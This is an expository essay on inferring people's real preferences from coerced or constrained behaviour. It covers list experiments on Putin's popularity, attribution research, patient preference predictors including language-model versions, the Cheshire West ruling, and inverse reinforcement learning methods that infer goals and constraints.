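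The opposite problem is that people tend to undercount as a list gets longer, which researchers call artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues looked for it by adding a politician whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro or the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Any gap between the direct answers and the list estimate for these men probably came from the method. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) and found much larger gaps than before.

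| | Support when asked directly | Support from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2015 | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues think their list experiments probably understated support for every leader, and that Putin was roughly as popular as polls suggested. The lists put support for Putin about 20 percentage points below what direct questions found, which could mean that a fifth of Russians were pretending to support him. But the gap was about as large for Brezhnev, who died in 1982 and whom people had little reason to pretend to support. The researchers now warn others not to use list experiments on political leaders without a similar comparison.

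I think their conclusion is reasonable but less secure than it looks in the table. In June 2022, four months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's gap was 7 points larger than Castro's, but this difference is well within the margin of error and could reflect either fear or chance. When the same survey used a different kind of list, Castro's gap was larger.

The results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny are also hard to interpret. In early 2021, just after his arrest, 20 to 22 percent of respondents said directly that they supported him, and the list estimates ranged from 15 to 23 percent. These similar figures suggest that few people were hiding their support. But if the lists understated support for Navalny as they did for Brezhnev, more Russians supported him than said so, and some were hiding their support for the opposition.

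Even an honest answer might not show what a person would think in freer conditions. Frye and colleagues note that state media may have shaped respondents' opinions of Putin. A list experiment can detect lying to interviewers, but not opinions that have adapted to what people were allowed to hear.

### Reading an essay that someone had to write

Most listeners hear one person and have to judge how much the situation explains what he says. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) reports three experiments on this judgment. Participants read or heard a speech on a controversial subject and estimated the speaker's true attitude. Some learned that the speaker had chosen his side, and others that it had been assigned to him. Carleton College gives the average estimates for essays about Fidel Castro, on a scale from 10 (strongly against him) to 70 (strongly for him).

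| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| The writer chose his side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Someone assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

The psychologist Harold Kelley later described a discounting principle, by which an observer should give less weight to one possible cause of an action when another plausible cause is present. If a teacher told a student to write an essay defending Castro, the instruction may explain the essay, so the essay is weaker evidence that the student likes Castro. Kelley also argued that an action that goes against pressure is stronger evidence, as when Katie Relf locked herself in her room.

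Readers discounted the assigned essays, but only by about half. The gap between the two essays was 42 points when writers had chosen their side and 21 when they hadn't. If readers had thought the assignment fully explained the essays, the second gap should have been close to zero. Psychologists named this tendency the correspondence bias, and it became a standard example of people ignoring the power of situations.

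When readers learned that the writer had no choice, their estimate of his support for Castro fell by 15.5 points for the pro-Castro essay but rose by only 5.5 for the anti-Castro essay. Jones and Harris had predicted that choice would matter more when few people would be expected to take the position. The readers' response was sensible, because most of them would have guessed that an American in the 1960s opposed Castro even without reading his essay.

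Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, deny that partial discounting is a mistake. In *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (2022), they object that critics judged observers by the wrong standard, one that assumes an instruction completely determines what a person does. Real instructions only make an action more likely, and observers seldom know by how much.

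Suppose a reader thinks that 30 percent of students favor Castro and that the assignment was equally likely to be strict or loose. If it was strict, every student would write the pro-Castro essay. If it was loose, 90 percent of Castro's supporters would write it, but only 30 percent of other students would. Averaged over the two cases, 95 percent of supporters and 65 percent of other students would write the essay. By Bayes' rule, the essay raises the probability that its writer favors Castro from 30 percent to about 39 percent. The reader should also become more confident that the assignment was strict, from 50 percent to about 68 percent. Only a reader who was certain from the start that the assignment was strict should learn nothing about the writer.

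This is a good defense of the direction of readers' judgments, but not necessarily of their size. Glenn Reeder and colleagues (1989) had people read essays that other participants had written under instruction. The readers placed the writers' views closer to the essays than the writers themselves did. A reader could reason well but overestimate how easily students refuse assignments. His error would then be about the strength of the pressure, and telling him how many students had refused should correct it.

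Braghieri's research offers some evidence that people can allow for social pressure if they know roughly how strong it is. In a separate experiment, 656 students estimated what their peers privately believed. Orlando reports that they tended to take public answers at face value unless something drew their attention to the pressure. When they had to estimate private averages from public answers, they tended instead to exaggerate how much pressure had distorted the answers. But an earlier group, who had first seen two real examples of how public and private answers compared, didn't exaggerate the distortion overall.

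### How well people read choices

Inferring a person's values from a free choice should be easier than inferring them from a coerced statement. In their 2017 work on inverse decision-making, Jern, Lucas and Kemp found that people's judgments about simple choices mostly match an ideal observer's calculations. This shows that people reason sensibly from choices, but not whether their conclusions are correct. Testing that requires a chooser whose preferences the researcher knows.

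In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had 83 participants each watch four computer characters choose between two ways of dividing points with another player, and predict what each character would choose next. The researchers programmed one character to maximize the two players' total, one to maximize only its own points, one to beat the other player, and one to lose points.

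Single choices often revealed little. When one option gave the chooser 4 more points and the other player 2 more, the first three characters all took it. Giving up 2 points to give the other player 4 was much more informative, because the selfish and competitive characters never did it.

Stanley and colleagues compared several explanations of the participants' predictions, using a score on which lower is better. A model that updated by Bayes' rule after every choice scored 5,811. A version that never updated scored 10,684, and one that used only the latest choice scored 12,058. Models that sorted characters into a few fixed types also did worse, with the best of more than 15,000 scoring about 8,470. Participants apparently placed each character on a continuous scale of selfishness and generosity, and revised that placement as evidence came in.

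The researchers also simulated ideal observers to see how much anyone could learn from 24 such choices. The observers' estimates of a chooser's generosity correlated with its true generosity at about 0.94 when the chooser was consistent and about 0.82 when it was erratic. The simulated observers reasoned exactly according to the model, so human observers would probably do worse.

In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting one another's choices. Most put some weight on a stranger's points but about nine times as much on their own, and the students correctly predicted that self-interest would dominate. But they initially expected others to mind falling behind more than getting ahead, when the reverse was true.

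The predictors could see both options, and the rules gave the chooser no reason to fear the other player within a round. The nurse who heard Miss T refuse a transfusion had neither advantage, because she didn't know what Miss T's mother had just said or what Miss T thought would happen if she disagreed with her mother.

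## Working out what a patient who cannot decide would have wanted

Once Miss T was unconscious, nobody could ask her again about the transfusion. Doctors often have to decide for patients who left even fewer clues about their wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. Her doctors discussed with her family whether to continue it, but S had never written down what she would want, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed.

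An advance directive is a document in which someone records, while she can still decide, which treatments she would want if she lost that ability. Most people never write one, and no directive can cover every illness. A directive may also reflect pressure on the person who signed it. If Miss T had signed one a year earlier with her mother in the room, it would have raised the same doubts as her refusal in hospital.

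When there is no directive to follow, doctors in most American states ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, for a substituted judgment, meaning the decision the patient would make if she still could.

### How often surrogates are right

Surrogates correctly predict patients' treatment preferences about 68 percent of the time, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). The figure comes from 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described an imaginary situation to patients who could still make decisions, asked what they would want, and separately asked each surrogate to guess the patient's answer. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake up. Patients said whether they would want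 doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and surrogates predicted their answers.

How impressive 68 percent is depends on how much the patients' answers varied. In a national survey of 1,311 American adults, 75 percent said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who always guessed "no" would be right 75 percent of the time. If patients were evenly divided on a question, the stranger would be right only half the time, and a surrogate who scored 68 percent would clearly know something about the patient. The overall average of 68 percent doesn't separate these cases.

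Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no more accurate after talking to the patient about her wishes, and that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those the law assigned. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median rate of agreement of 71 percent and more mixed evidence on talking. In one study of 50 pairs, accuracy was 29 percent higher when the patient and surrogate had previously discussed the patient's preferences, though those pairs may simply have been closer. But in another study, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher guessed better than surrogates who didn't.

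Real decisions are probably harder than these exercises, because the surrogate is frightened or grieving and may not follow the medical details. Some surrogates also decide by what is best for the patient instead of trying to predict what she would have chosen. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* said they had done this.

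### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues wondered whether a computer could predict a patient's wishes as accurately as surrogates do, using only demographic and medical details. In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. His doctor enters these facts, and the computer shows how many similar people would want antibiotics.

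The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists what their surveys would collect from a large number of people: demographic facts, health, general attitudes and values, relevant experiences, and preferences in imaginary medical situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate how likely she would be to want a particular treatment. Surrogates could use the estimate as one piece of evidence or, more radically, the estimate could replace the surrogates.

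The first version, from 2007, was a single rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. These cases were probably easier to predict than average.

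A surrogate and a rule that predicts the majority's choice can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different patients. If 75 percent of patients would refuse treatment in a coma scenario, the rule is wrong about all of the other 25 percent. A surrogate might judge most of those patients correctly but make more mistakes about the majority. This difference matters most for people with unusual values. A predictor that left out religion would classify a Jehovah's Witness as willing to accept a blood transfusion, because nearly everyone else is.

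Georg Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on aging and retirement, and tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The best average accuracy was 70.6 percent.

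All three models did better than the participants' own partners. That comparison is more useful than comparing 70.6 percent with the 68 percent from older studies, which used different participants and questions. It would also help to know how much better the models did than a constant guess. If 60 percent of the participants wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would score 60 percent.

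### Predicting from the patient's own records

Critics object that such a tool treats a patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues propose a personalized predictor, called P4, to meet this objection. Developers would take a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and train it further on text by or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions from her health records. She could also answer questionnaires about hypothetical illnesses, or play a game that made her choose between, say, a longer life and a more independent one. If she had already lost the capacity to decide, relatives could answer questions about her.

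The model would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be and how strongly she would feel. It would also predict how she would want others to decide for her, such as how much say her family should have. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue even if most young women like her would not. Her family and doctors would weigh this prediction with everything else they knew and remain responsible for the decision.

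Tests of language models have been small or indirect so far. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, samples of people's choices between treatments and had it predict their other choices. It was right about 70 percent of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten, then leveled off.

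NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype. The project now describes its system as a "co-pilot" that helps people apply their values to medical decisions. If people use a tool to make up their minds, they may agree with it partly because it influenced them.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites as encouraging a study that simulated 1,052 people from long interviews. The simulations scored about 85 percent on a social survey, and the paper says that such accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the score was the simulations' rate of agreement with people's answers, divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated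 80 percent of their answers, a score of 85 percent would mean that the simulations matched only 68 percent of people's answers.

Nobody can predict an answer perfectly if the person would answer differently next week. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make decisions for them in five imaginary medical situations, and nine changed at least one of their stated preferences along the way. Some of these changes were attempts to steer the agent rather than changes of mind. But the preferences that varied most were about the goals of care, pain and cost, which would matter a great deal in a hospital.

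A predictor can supply evidence about S's values, but it can't consent for her, and even a perfect prediction would not be her own decision. Marco Annoni, another bioethicist, doubts that a predictor can respect the autonomy of someone who has lost the capacity to decide. Earp (2025) agrees with him that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying a person's treatment preferences.

### Preferences that a predictor might repeat

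Riddle raises a different problem in *Social Coercion, Patient Preferences, and AI-Substituted Judgments* (2024). A predictor may reproduce preferences that people formed under social coercion, especially where attitudes to disability are involved. Suppose a woman has heard all her life that it is better to die than to depend on others. She tells a researcher that she would refuse a ventilator if she were paralyzed, and writes the same in her diary. A predictor trained on either source would predict that she would refuse. If her doctors followed that prediction, she could die because of an attitude she might have dropped after meeting people who live well on ventilators.

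A population-based predictor could have the same flaw on a larger scale. Its surveys would mostly reach people without the patient's condition, who tend to rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do.

Other critics worry about training a model on a patient's social media posts. People post the version of their lives they want others to see, and may hide opinions that would bring disapproval, so the model's predictions could reflect the patient's public image rather than their actual values.

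Earp and colleagues reply that developers can use interviews, questionnaires and health records alongside posts or instead of them. They also point out that ordinary care planning has the same problem. Someone discussing her wishes in front of a doctor or relative may stress family and religion and play down her desire for freedom. They think this may be unavoidable in any method where other people will learn what the patient said.

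This is a good reply to the worry about social media. Doctors have to choose among imperfect sources, and anyone who rejects a predictor because people misrepresent themselves should have similar doubts about bedside conversations.

It doesn't answer Riddle's objection, though. The woman with the diary sincerely believes she would be better off dead and isn't presenting herself to anyone, so a more private source would only record that belief more faithfully. Earp and colleagues discuss Riddle only when addressing a separate worry, that predictors would push clinicians out of decisions.

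Relatives and doctors have surely absorbed the same attitudes, and a human surrogate may be more prejudiced than a predictor. But relatives' prejudices differ, and another relative or a doctor can question them. If many hospitals used one predictor, it would repeat the same error for every similar patient, and people might find a percentage on a screen harder to dispute than a relative's opinion. Some of the interviewed surrogates feared that predictors would be biased against minority groups, or that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care.

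Another point from Earp and colleagues might lead to a better answer to Riddle. If a patient would have refused an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles, they think the prediction should reflect her deeper values rather than the choice she would in fact have made. Perhaps the same should apply when her choice would have come from an absorbed prejudice.

Someone with a fear of needles usually knows that the fear gets in the way of what she wants, but the woman with the diary may regard her view of dependence as one of her values. A designer who "corrected" every refusal involving disability would also overrule people who had thought hard about such a life, or had lived it, and still didn't want it. To tell the two groups apart, the designer would need to know how each person came to her view and whether better information would change it, which emails and health records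 will rarely show.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Researchers can't settle the dispute by showing that a predictor is accurate, because they measure accuracy against what people say about imaginary situations. If those answers are distorted, a predictor that repeats the distortion will score as accurate.

Suppose 100 people say whether they would accept a ventilator if they were paralyzed. These invented figures compare their answers with the answers they would give if they knew much more about living that way.

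| People | Answer in the survey | Answer if better informed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20 | Refuse | Accept |
| 30 | Accept | Accept |

If 20 out of 100 people give survey answers that differ from their informed wishes, a predictor that reproduces every answer will score 100 percent but be wrong about what those 20 people would want if informed. A predictor that gets everyone's informed wishes right will score only 80 percent, because 20 of its predictions won't match the survey. A hospital that chose between them by score would therefore buy the one that is worse at predicting informed wishes.

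Something like this could happen with the question Starke and colleagues used. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older adults in Switzerland who overestimated how many people survive resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model could predict those people's answers very well and repeat their mistake. The 68 percent figure for surrogates has the same weakness, since a surrogate who guesses a misinformed answer is counted as correct.

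The scores also fit poorly with what Earp and colleagues want their predictor to do. They recommend testing it against the preferences competent people state in carefully described scenarios. If the predictor discounted someone's fear of needles and predicted that she would accept a drip, but she told the researchers she would refuse one, the test would count the prediction as an error.

Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. This would replace imaginary illnesses with real ones, but they admit that a serious illness can change what a person wants, so a patient's answer afterwards may differ from the one she would have given before. The follow-up would also miss patients who die.

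Mistaken beliefs about survival are fairly easy to test for. Researchers could tell people the true survival rates, ask again, and see whether the predictor better fits their first answers or their second. They could do something similar for disability by letting people spend time with those who live with the condition. A predictor that matched the first answers much better than the second would reflect what people had assumed. These tests wouldn't reveal what a particular unconscious patient would have said after such a meeting, but they would show surrogates which predictions to distrust.

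### Reading the patient's own words

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalized predictor fails whether or not the patient's records contain evidence of her own preferences about the decision. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to read it themselves. Without such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general text it was first trained on, so its answer is a guess about people in general. Starke and Jox (2024) had already warned in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that a personalized model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even for a patient who held the opposite view.

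The second case may do harm, because a model trained on a patient's emails might take a guess about what similar people want and put it in her own style. Her husband would have no easy way to tell that the guess wasn't based on her views. With a population-based predictor, he would be told that the guess came from data on similar people.

Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment, with the date, source and context of each.

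A reader needs context, such as the recipient and date of a message, to judge whether someone was under pressure. Suppose Miss T had once written in an email that she would never accept blood. Her doctors could give it far more weight if she had sent it to a friend who disliked the faith than if she had sent it to her mother. Training a model on the email mixes its words with everything else she wrote and usually loses the recipient and date.

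Earp and colleagues say that their predictor could also give reasons, such as a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live like his friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. But a language model can invent an email, so a family would have to see the original before relying on it. They would then be using the predictor much as Marchegiani wants them to use the retriever.

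Evidence about a person's values often consists of many hints, each too weak to be worth showing to a family on its own. Suppose ten independent remarks are each one and a half times as likely to come from someone who would refuse a treatment as from someone who would accept it. If the chance of refusal starts at 50 percent, one remark raises it to 60 percent, and all ten raise it to about 98 percent. A model might combine such hints better than a tired relative reading through them.

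Marchegiani could answer that the weight of each hint has to come from data about other people, so the prediction would still depend partly on the group. That is true, but a relative interpreting an old email also draws on experience of what people usually mean by such things. Another problem is that real remarks are rarely independent. Ten posts written for the same disapproving audience may provide little more evidence than one, and a model that counted them separately would make predictions with far too much confidence.

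### Going along with care

Some patients who can't make decisions about their care can still show how they feel about it. A man with dementia may brighten when one nurse comes in and push another away. Earp and colleagues think doctors should look into such attitudes, which may be clues to what the patient used to want and may also deserve weight in their own right. But many patients go along with whatever the staff arrange.

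In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court decided whether compliance of this kind affects a person's legal right to liberty. The case concerned three people with learning disabilities. One of them, called MIG by the courts, lived with a foster mother she was devoted to. MIG had never tried to leave by herself, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had. The Court of Appeal had treated her lack of objection as a reason to find that she was not deprived of her liberty.

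The Supreme Court disagreed, by four judges to three in MIG's case. Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment, asked whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Whether MIG was content made no difference under that test. Like Wendy in Olsaretti's example, who likes her city but couldn't get past the fence, MIG was content where she was but not free to leave.

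MIG's compliance couldn't settle the matter because she lacked the capacity to consent. A competent adult can agree to live under supervision, but MIG's going along with it could not have the same legal effect. Lady Hale also thought that people as vulnerable as MIG need regular independent checks on whether their care is still in their interests. The ruling didn't imply that MIG's home was bad for her or that she should leave, since a deprivation of liberty can be lawful if the proper authority approves it.

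Compliance is also weak evidence of contentment. Suppose 95 percent of residents who like a care home never object to living there, and 85 percent of those who would rather live elsewhere never object either. Some of the unhappy residents don't object because they are sedated, others because they have given up or do not know they could live elsewhere. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a resident likes the home, the absence of objections raises that chance to only about 53 percent, while an objection lowers it to 25 percent. An inspector who visited only the residents who objected would miss 85 percent of the unhappy ones.

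The Attorney General for Northern Ireland later asked the Supreme Court to consider a proposed change to Northern Ireland's code of practice. The change would allow people aged 16 or over who lacked capacity to validly consent to their confinement through their wishes and feelings. The court heard the reference in October 2025.

The proposal would give legal authority to a resident's apparent happiness, which is usually only evidence. There is a case for this, because formal reviews can be intrusive and someone who is plainly happy at home may gain little from them. But the people deciding whether a resident is happy would often be the people who run her care, and she could seem happy only because she has learned not to complain.

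MIG's affection for her foster mother was good evidence that she wanted to live with her, but much weaker evidence that she wanted such close supervision, because she could not live there without it. To find out, her carers would have had to offer her a little more freedom in the same home and see whether she used it.

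## Algorithms that infer goals from behaviour

MIG's carers could have given her more freedom to see whether she used it. A computer program that learns from records of behavior usually can't run such a test. The main method for inferring goals from such records is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers choose a reward, a number that scores the program's actions, and the program learns to act in ways that score highly. The inverse method starts with someone's behavior and looks for the reward that would best explain it.

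Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring goals from behavior in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a goal to pursue. Knowing the goal can be more useful than copying the behavior. A program that copied a commuter's route would fail when a road closed, but one given her goal of reaching work by nine could look for another route. Engineers have used goals inferred from human drivers to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads.

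### A commuter and a missing train

A state is the situation someone is in, such as standing at the station at eight o'clock. An action is something she can do in that state, and it leads to a new state. The reward function gives each action in each state a number for how much she wants it, and the reward for a whole journey is the sum of these numbers.

People don't always take the best option, so most algorithms assume that they choose better options *more often*. The usual formula is the softmax rule:

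P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β measures how consistently the person chooses. Someone with a β of 0 picks at random, while someone with a very high β almost always takes the best option.

Suppose a commuter takes the bus. She is either a speed-lover or a saver, and β is 1.

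| | Value of train | Value of bus | Chance of taking the bus if both run | Chance if only the bus runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-lover | 2 | 0 | 12% | 100% |
| Saver | 0 | 2 | 88% | 100% |

The saver's 88 percent chance of taking the bus is exp(2) ÷ [exp(2) + exp(0)], or 7.39 ÷ 8.39. If the algorithm starts with even odds and assumes that both the bus and the train were available, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is a saver to 88 percent. But if only the bus ran, both types would have taken it, and the probability should stay at 50 percent.

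More data makes the mistake worse. Each bus trip multiplies the odds that she is a saver by 7.39, so after five trips the algorithm would calculate odds of about 22,000 to 1, even if she would take a train every day given the chance.

A more careful algorithm would treat the train's existence as uncertain too. If it starts with a 50 percent chance that there is a train, one bus trip raises the probability that she is a saver to 63 percent. After 20 bus trips in a row, that probability falls back to 52 percent, and the probability that there is no train reaches 96 percent. With a train available, even a saver with a β of 1 would take it about one day in eight, so 20 bus trips in a row would be unlikely. If savers never took the train, the probability that she is a saver would stay at 67 percent after any number of bus trips, because the algorithm could not distinguish thrift from a missing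 train.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when an algorithm is wrong about a person's options. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye and she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

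Researchers tested the effect of wrong assumptions about a person's options by simulating a person crossing a grid partly covered in lava. Her reward depended on how much lava she crossed, how long she took and whether she reached the goal. She chose the best route from her option set. An algorithm then inferred her reward from that route, once assuming her real options and once assuming a wrong set, and planned a new route from each inferred reward. Regret is how much worse the plan based on the wrong set was than the plan based on the real one, measured by her true reward. Negative regret means that the wrong assumption led to a better plan.

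Freedman and colleagues sorted the errors into five classes, based on which options the algorithm got wrong and whether the person could take the best option in either set.

| Class | Error in the assumed options | Could the person take the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
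| B2 | Adds some | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the error often didn't change the algorithm's plan. The high average for B3 came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

In those cases, the algorithm can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a worker can choose only between two dangerous jobs and takes the slightly safer one. An analyst doesn't know about the worse job and wrongly assumes that she could have had several safe ones. Her job is the most dangerous on his list, so he concludes that she likes danger. If he had known about the worse job, he would have had some evidence that she was avoiding danger. The simulated person faced a similar choice when both of her routes crossed a lot of lava. She took the one with less, but the algorithm compared it with shorter routes that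 crossed even less lava, and inferred that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that A1 and A2 errors cancel out on average if they are equally common and the person would choose the same thing from either set. The errors probably don't cancel out in studies of poverty, because observers seem much more likely to imagine options that people don't have than to overlook ones they do. Their experiments also drew the option sets at random, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Poverty tends to remove the best options, which makes B errors more likely.

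They advise assuming a large option set, since this makes the algorithm less likely to leave out the bad options a person avoided. This would help the analyst if it led him to include the worse job. But it doesn't prevent errors about someone who had only one option. The commuter with no train is a B2 case, and the algorithm still gets her preference backwards because its larger set contains nothing she considers worse than the bus.

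### Inferring the constraints as well

An algorithm can try to infer what people could do, rather than assume it, from the choices of several people who face the same constraints. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) give the example of drivers who must all obey the speed limit, although some want the shortest route and others prefer pleasant scenery. If people with different tastes all avoid something, that suggests a constraint.

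A test of the idea used a small grid with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and water. Two types of simulated traveler crossed it, one preferring grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter the water. The algorithm received ten unlabeled routes from each type, shuffled together. It was also given the number of types, but not which tiles were forbidden.

The algorithm repeats three steps. It estimates how likely each route is to have come from each type, then adjusts the two sets of preferences to fit. Finally, it considers the tiles that no traveler visited, and marks one as forbidden if doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more probable.

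The third step can classify a tile as forbidden when people merely disliked it or were indifferent to it. Under the softmax rule, the probability of a route depends on how many other routes were possible. Forbidding an unvisited tile removes some of those alternatives but none of the routes that people took, so it can never make the observed routes less probable. Suppose there are four equally attractive routes and nobody has used the fourth. Each observed trip has a probability of 25 percent if all four are open and 33 percent if the fourth is forbidden. Unless the programmers set a minimum improvement, the algorithm will forbid every unvisited tile if doing so makes the observed routes even slightly more probable.

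Shah and colleagues measure the improvement by the average change per trip in the logarithm of the probability, which is about 0.29 in this example. They tried minimum improvements from 0.01 to 2. The algorithm would close the fourth route with a minimum of 0.05 and leave it open with a minimum of 0.5. If the minimum is too low, the algorithm treats places as forbidden when people merely dislike them, and if it is too high, the algorithm misses real barriers.

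Averaging also discards useful evidence about how many trips the algorithm has watched. The improvement is 0.29 whether it has watched two trips or 200. But if the fourth route were open, there would be a 56 percent chance that neither of two trips used it, and almost no chance that none of 200 did.

In the illustrated test, the algorithm found the water but also marked as forbidden several dry tiles that nobody had visited. Over 50 runs, it found about 96 percent of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 13 percent of the tiles it marked were open. A version that treated all the travelers as one type did almost as well, finding 94 percent, with 14 percent of its marks wrong. Separating the travelers by preference therefore improved the search for constraints only slightly, at least on this small grid.

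A tile that no one crosses could be forbidden, disliked by everyone or out of the way. Similarly, if no woman in a set of employment records works in a shopping mall, the law may forbid it, or the women may all dislike the work or expect their neighbors to disapprove. Shah and colleagues hope to apply their method to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how they weigh survival against side effects. If no patient wanted a particular treatment, an algorithm could wrongly infer that it was unavailable to them.

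The method also can't represent a threat. It handles only absolute constraints, and it never marks an action as forbidden if even one person has taken it. If 999 patients agreed to sterilization to keep their benefits and one refused, the algorithm would treat refusal as an open option and would have to attribute the other 999 patients' agreement to what they wanted.

Some methods can use an unvisited place as stronger evidence of a constraint because they take the person's goal as given. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) have an algorithm generate higher-reward variations on an expert's route. Since the expert didn't take them, the algorithm treats them as evidence of a constraint. This is reasonable if the reward is right. But if the reward is based on saving time and the driver likes the coast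 road, the algorithm will infer that something blocks the motorway.

A constraint inferred from one person may not apply to another. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids a tree and also any combination of position and speed at which she could no longer avoid hitting it. They prove that, in an idealized case, an algorithm that infers constraints from behaviour learns this larger danger zone, not just the tree's location. The zone's size depends on how the car handles, so a car with better brakes could safely enter part of it. Similarly, a worker with no savings may never quit a job before finding another, although a worker with six months' savings could. An algorithm that learned from the first worker would wrongly treat doing so as impossible for the second.

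### Why behavior can't separate goals from planning

So far, the algorithms have assumed that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming this. They divide the explanation of a person's behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

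behavior = planner(reward)

Even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, every reward function fits that behavior when combined with a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behavior. The proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behavior.

Three explanations fit anyone's behavior perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person values. For a commuter who always takes the bus, they would be:

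| What she wants | How she plans | Why she takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action has zero reward | Acts the same way whatever the reward | It is what she does |
| Exactly what she does | Always picks the action with the highest reward | Taking the bus is her goal |
| Anything except what she does | Always picks the action with the lowest reward | She is perfectly bad at getting what she wants |

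Reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation leaves the behavior unchanged, which gives a more plausible-looking variant of the third explanation. In the earlier example, a saver with a β of 1 takes the bus 88 percent of the time when both the bus and the train run. A speed-lover with a β of −1, who tends to choose what she likes least, does the same. A free rail pass would please only one of them, even though they behave identically.

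When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behavior. The three useless explanations add only a few lines to that minimum, so they are close to the shortest possible. The reversed explanation is about as short as the one it reverses, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

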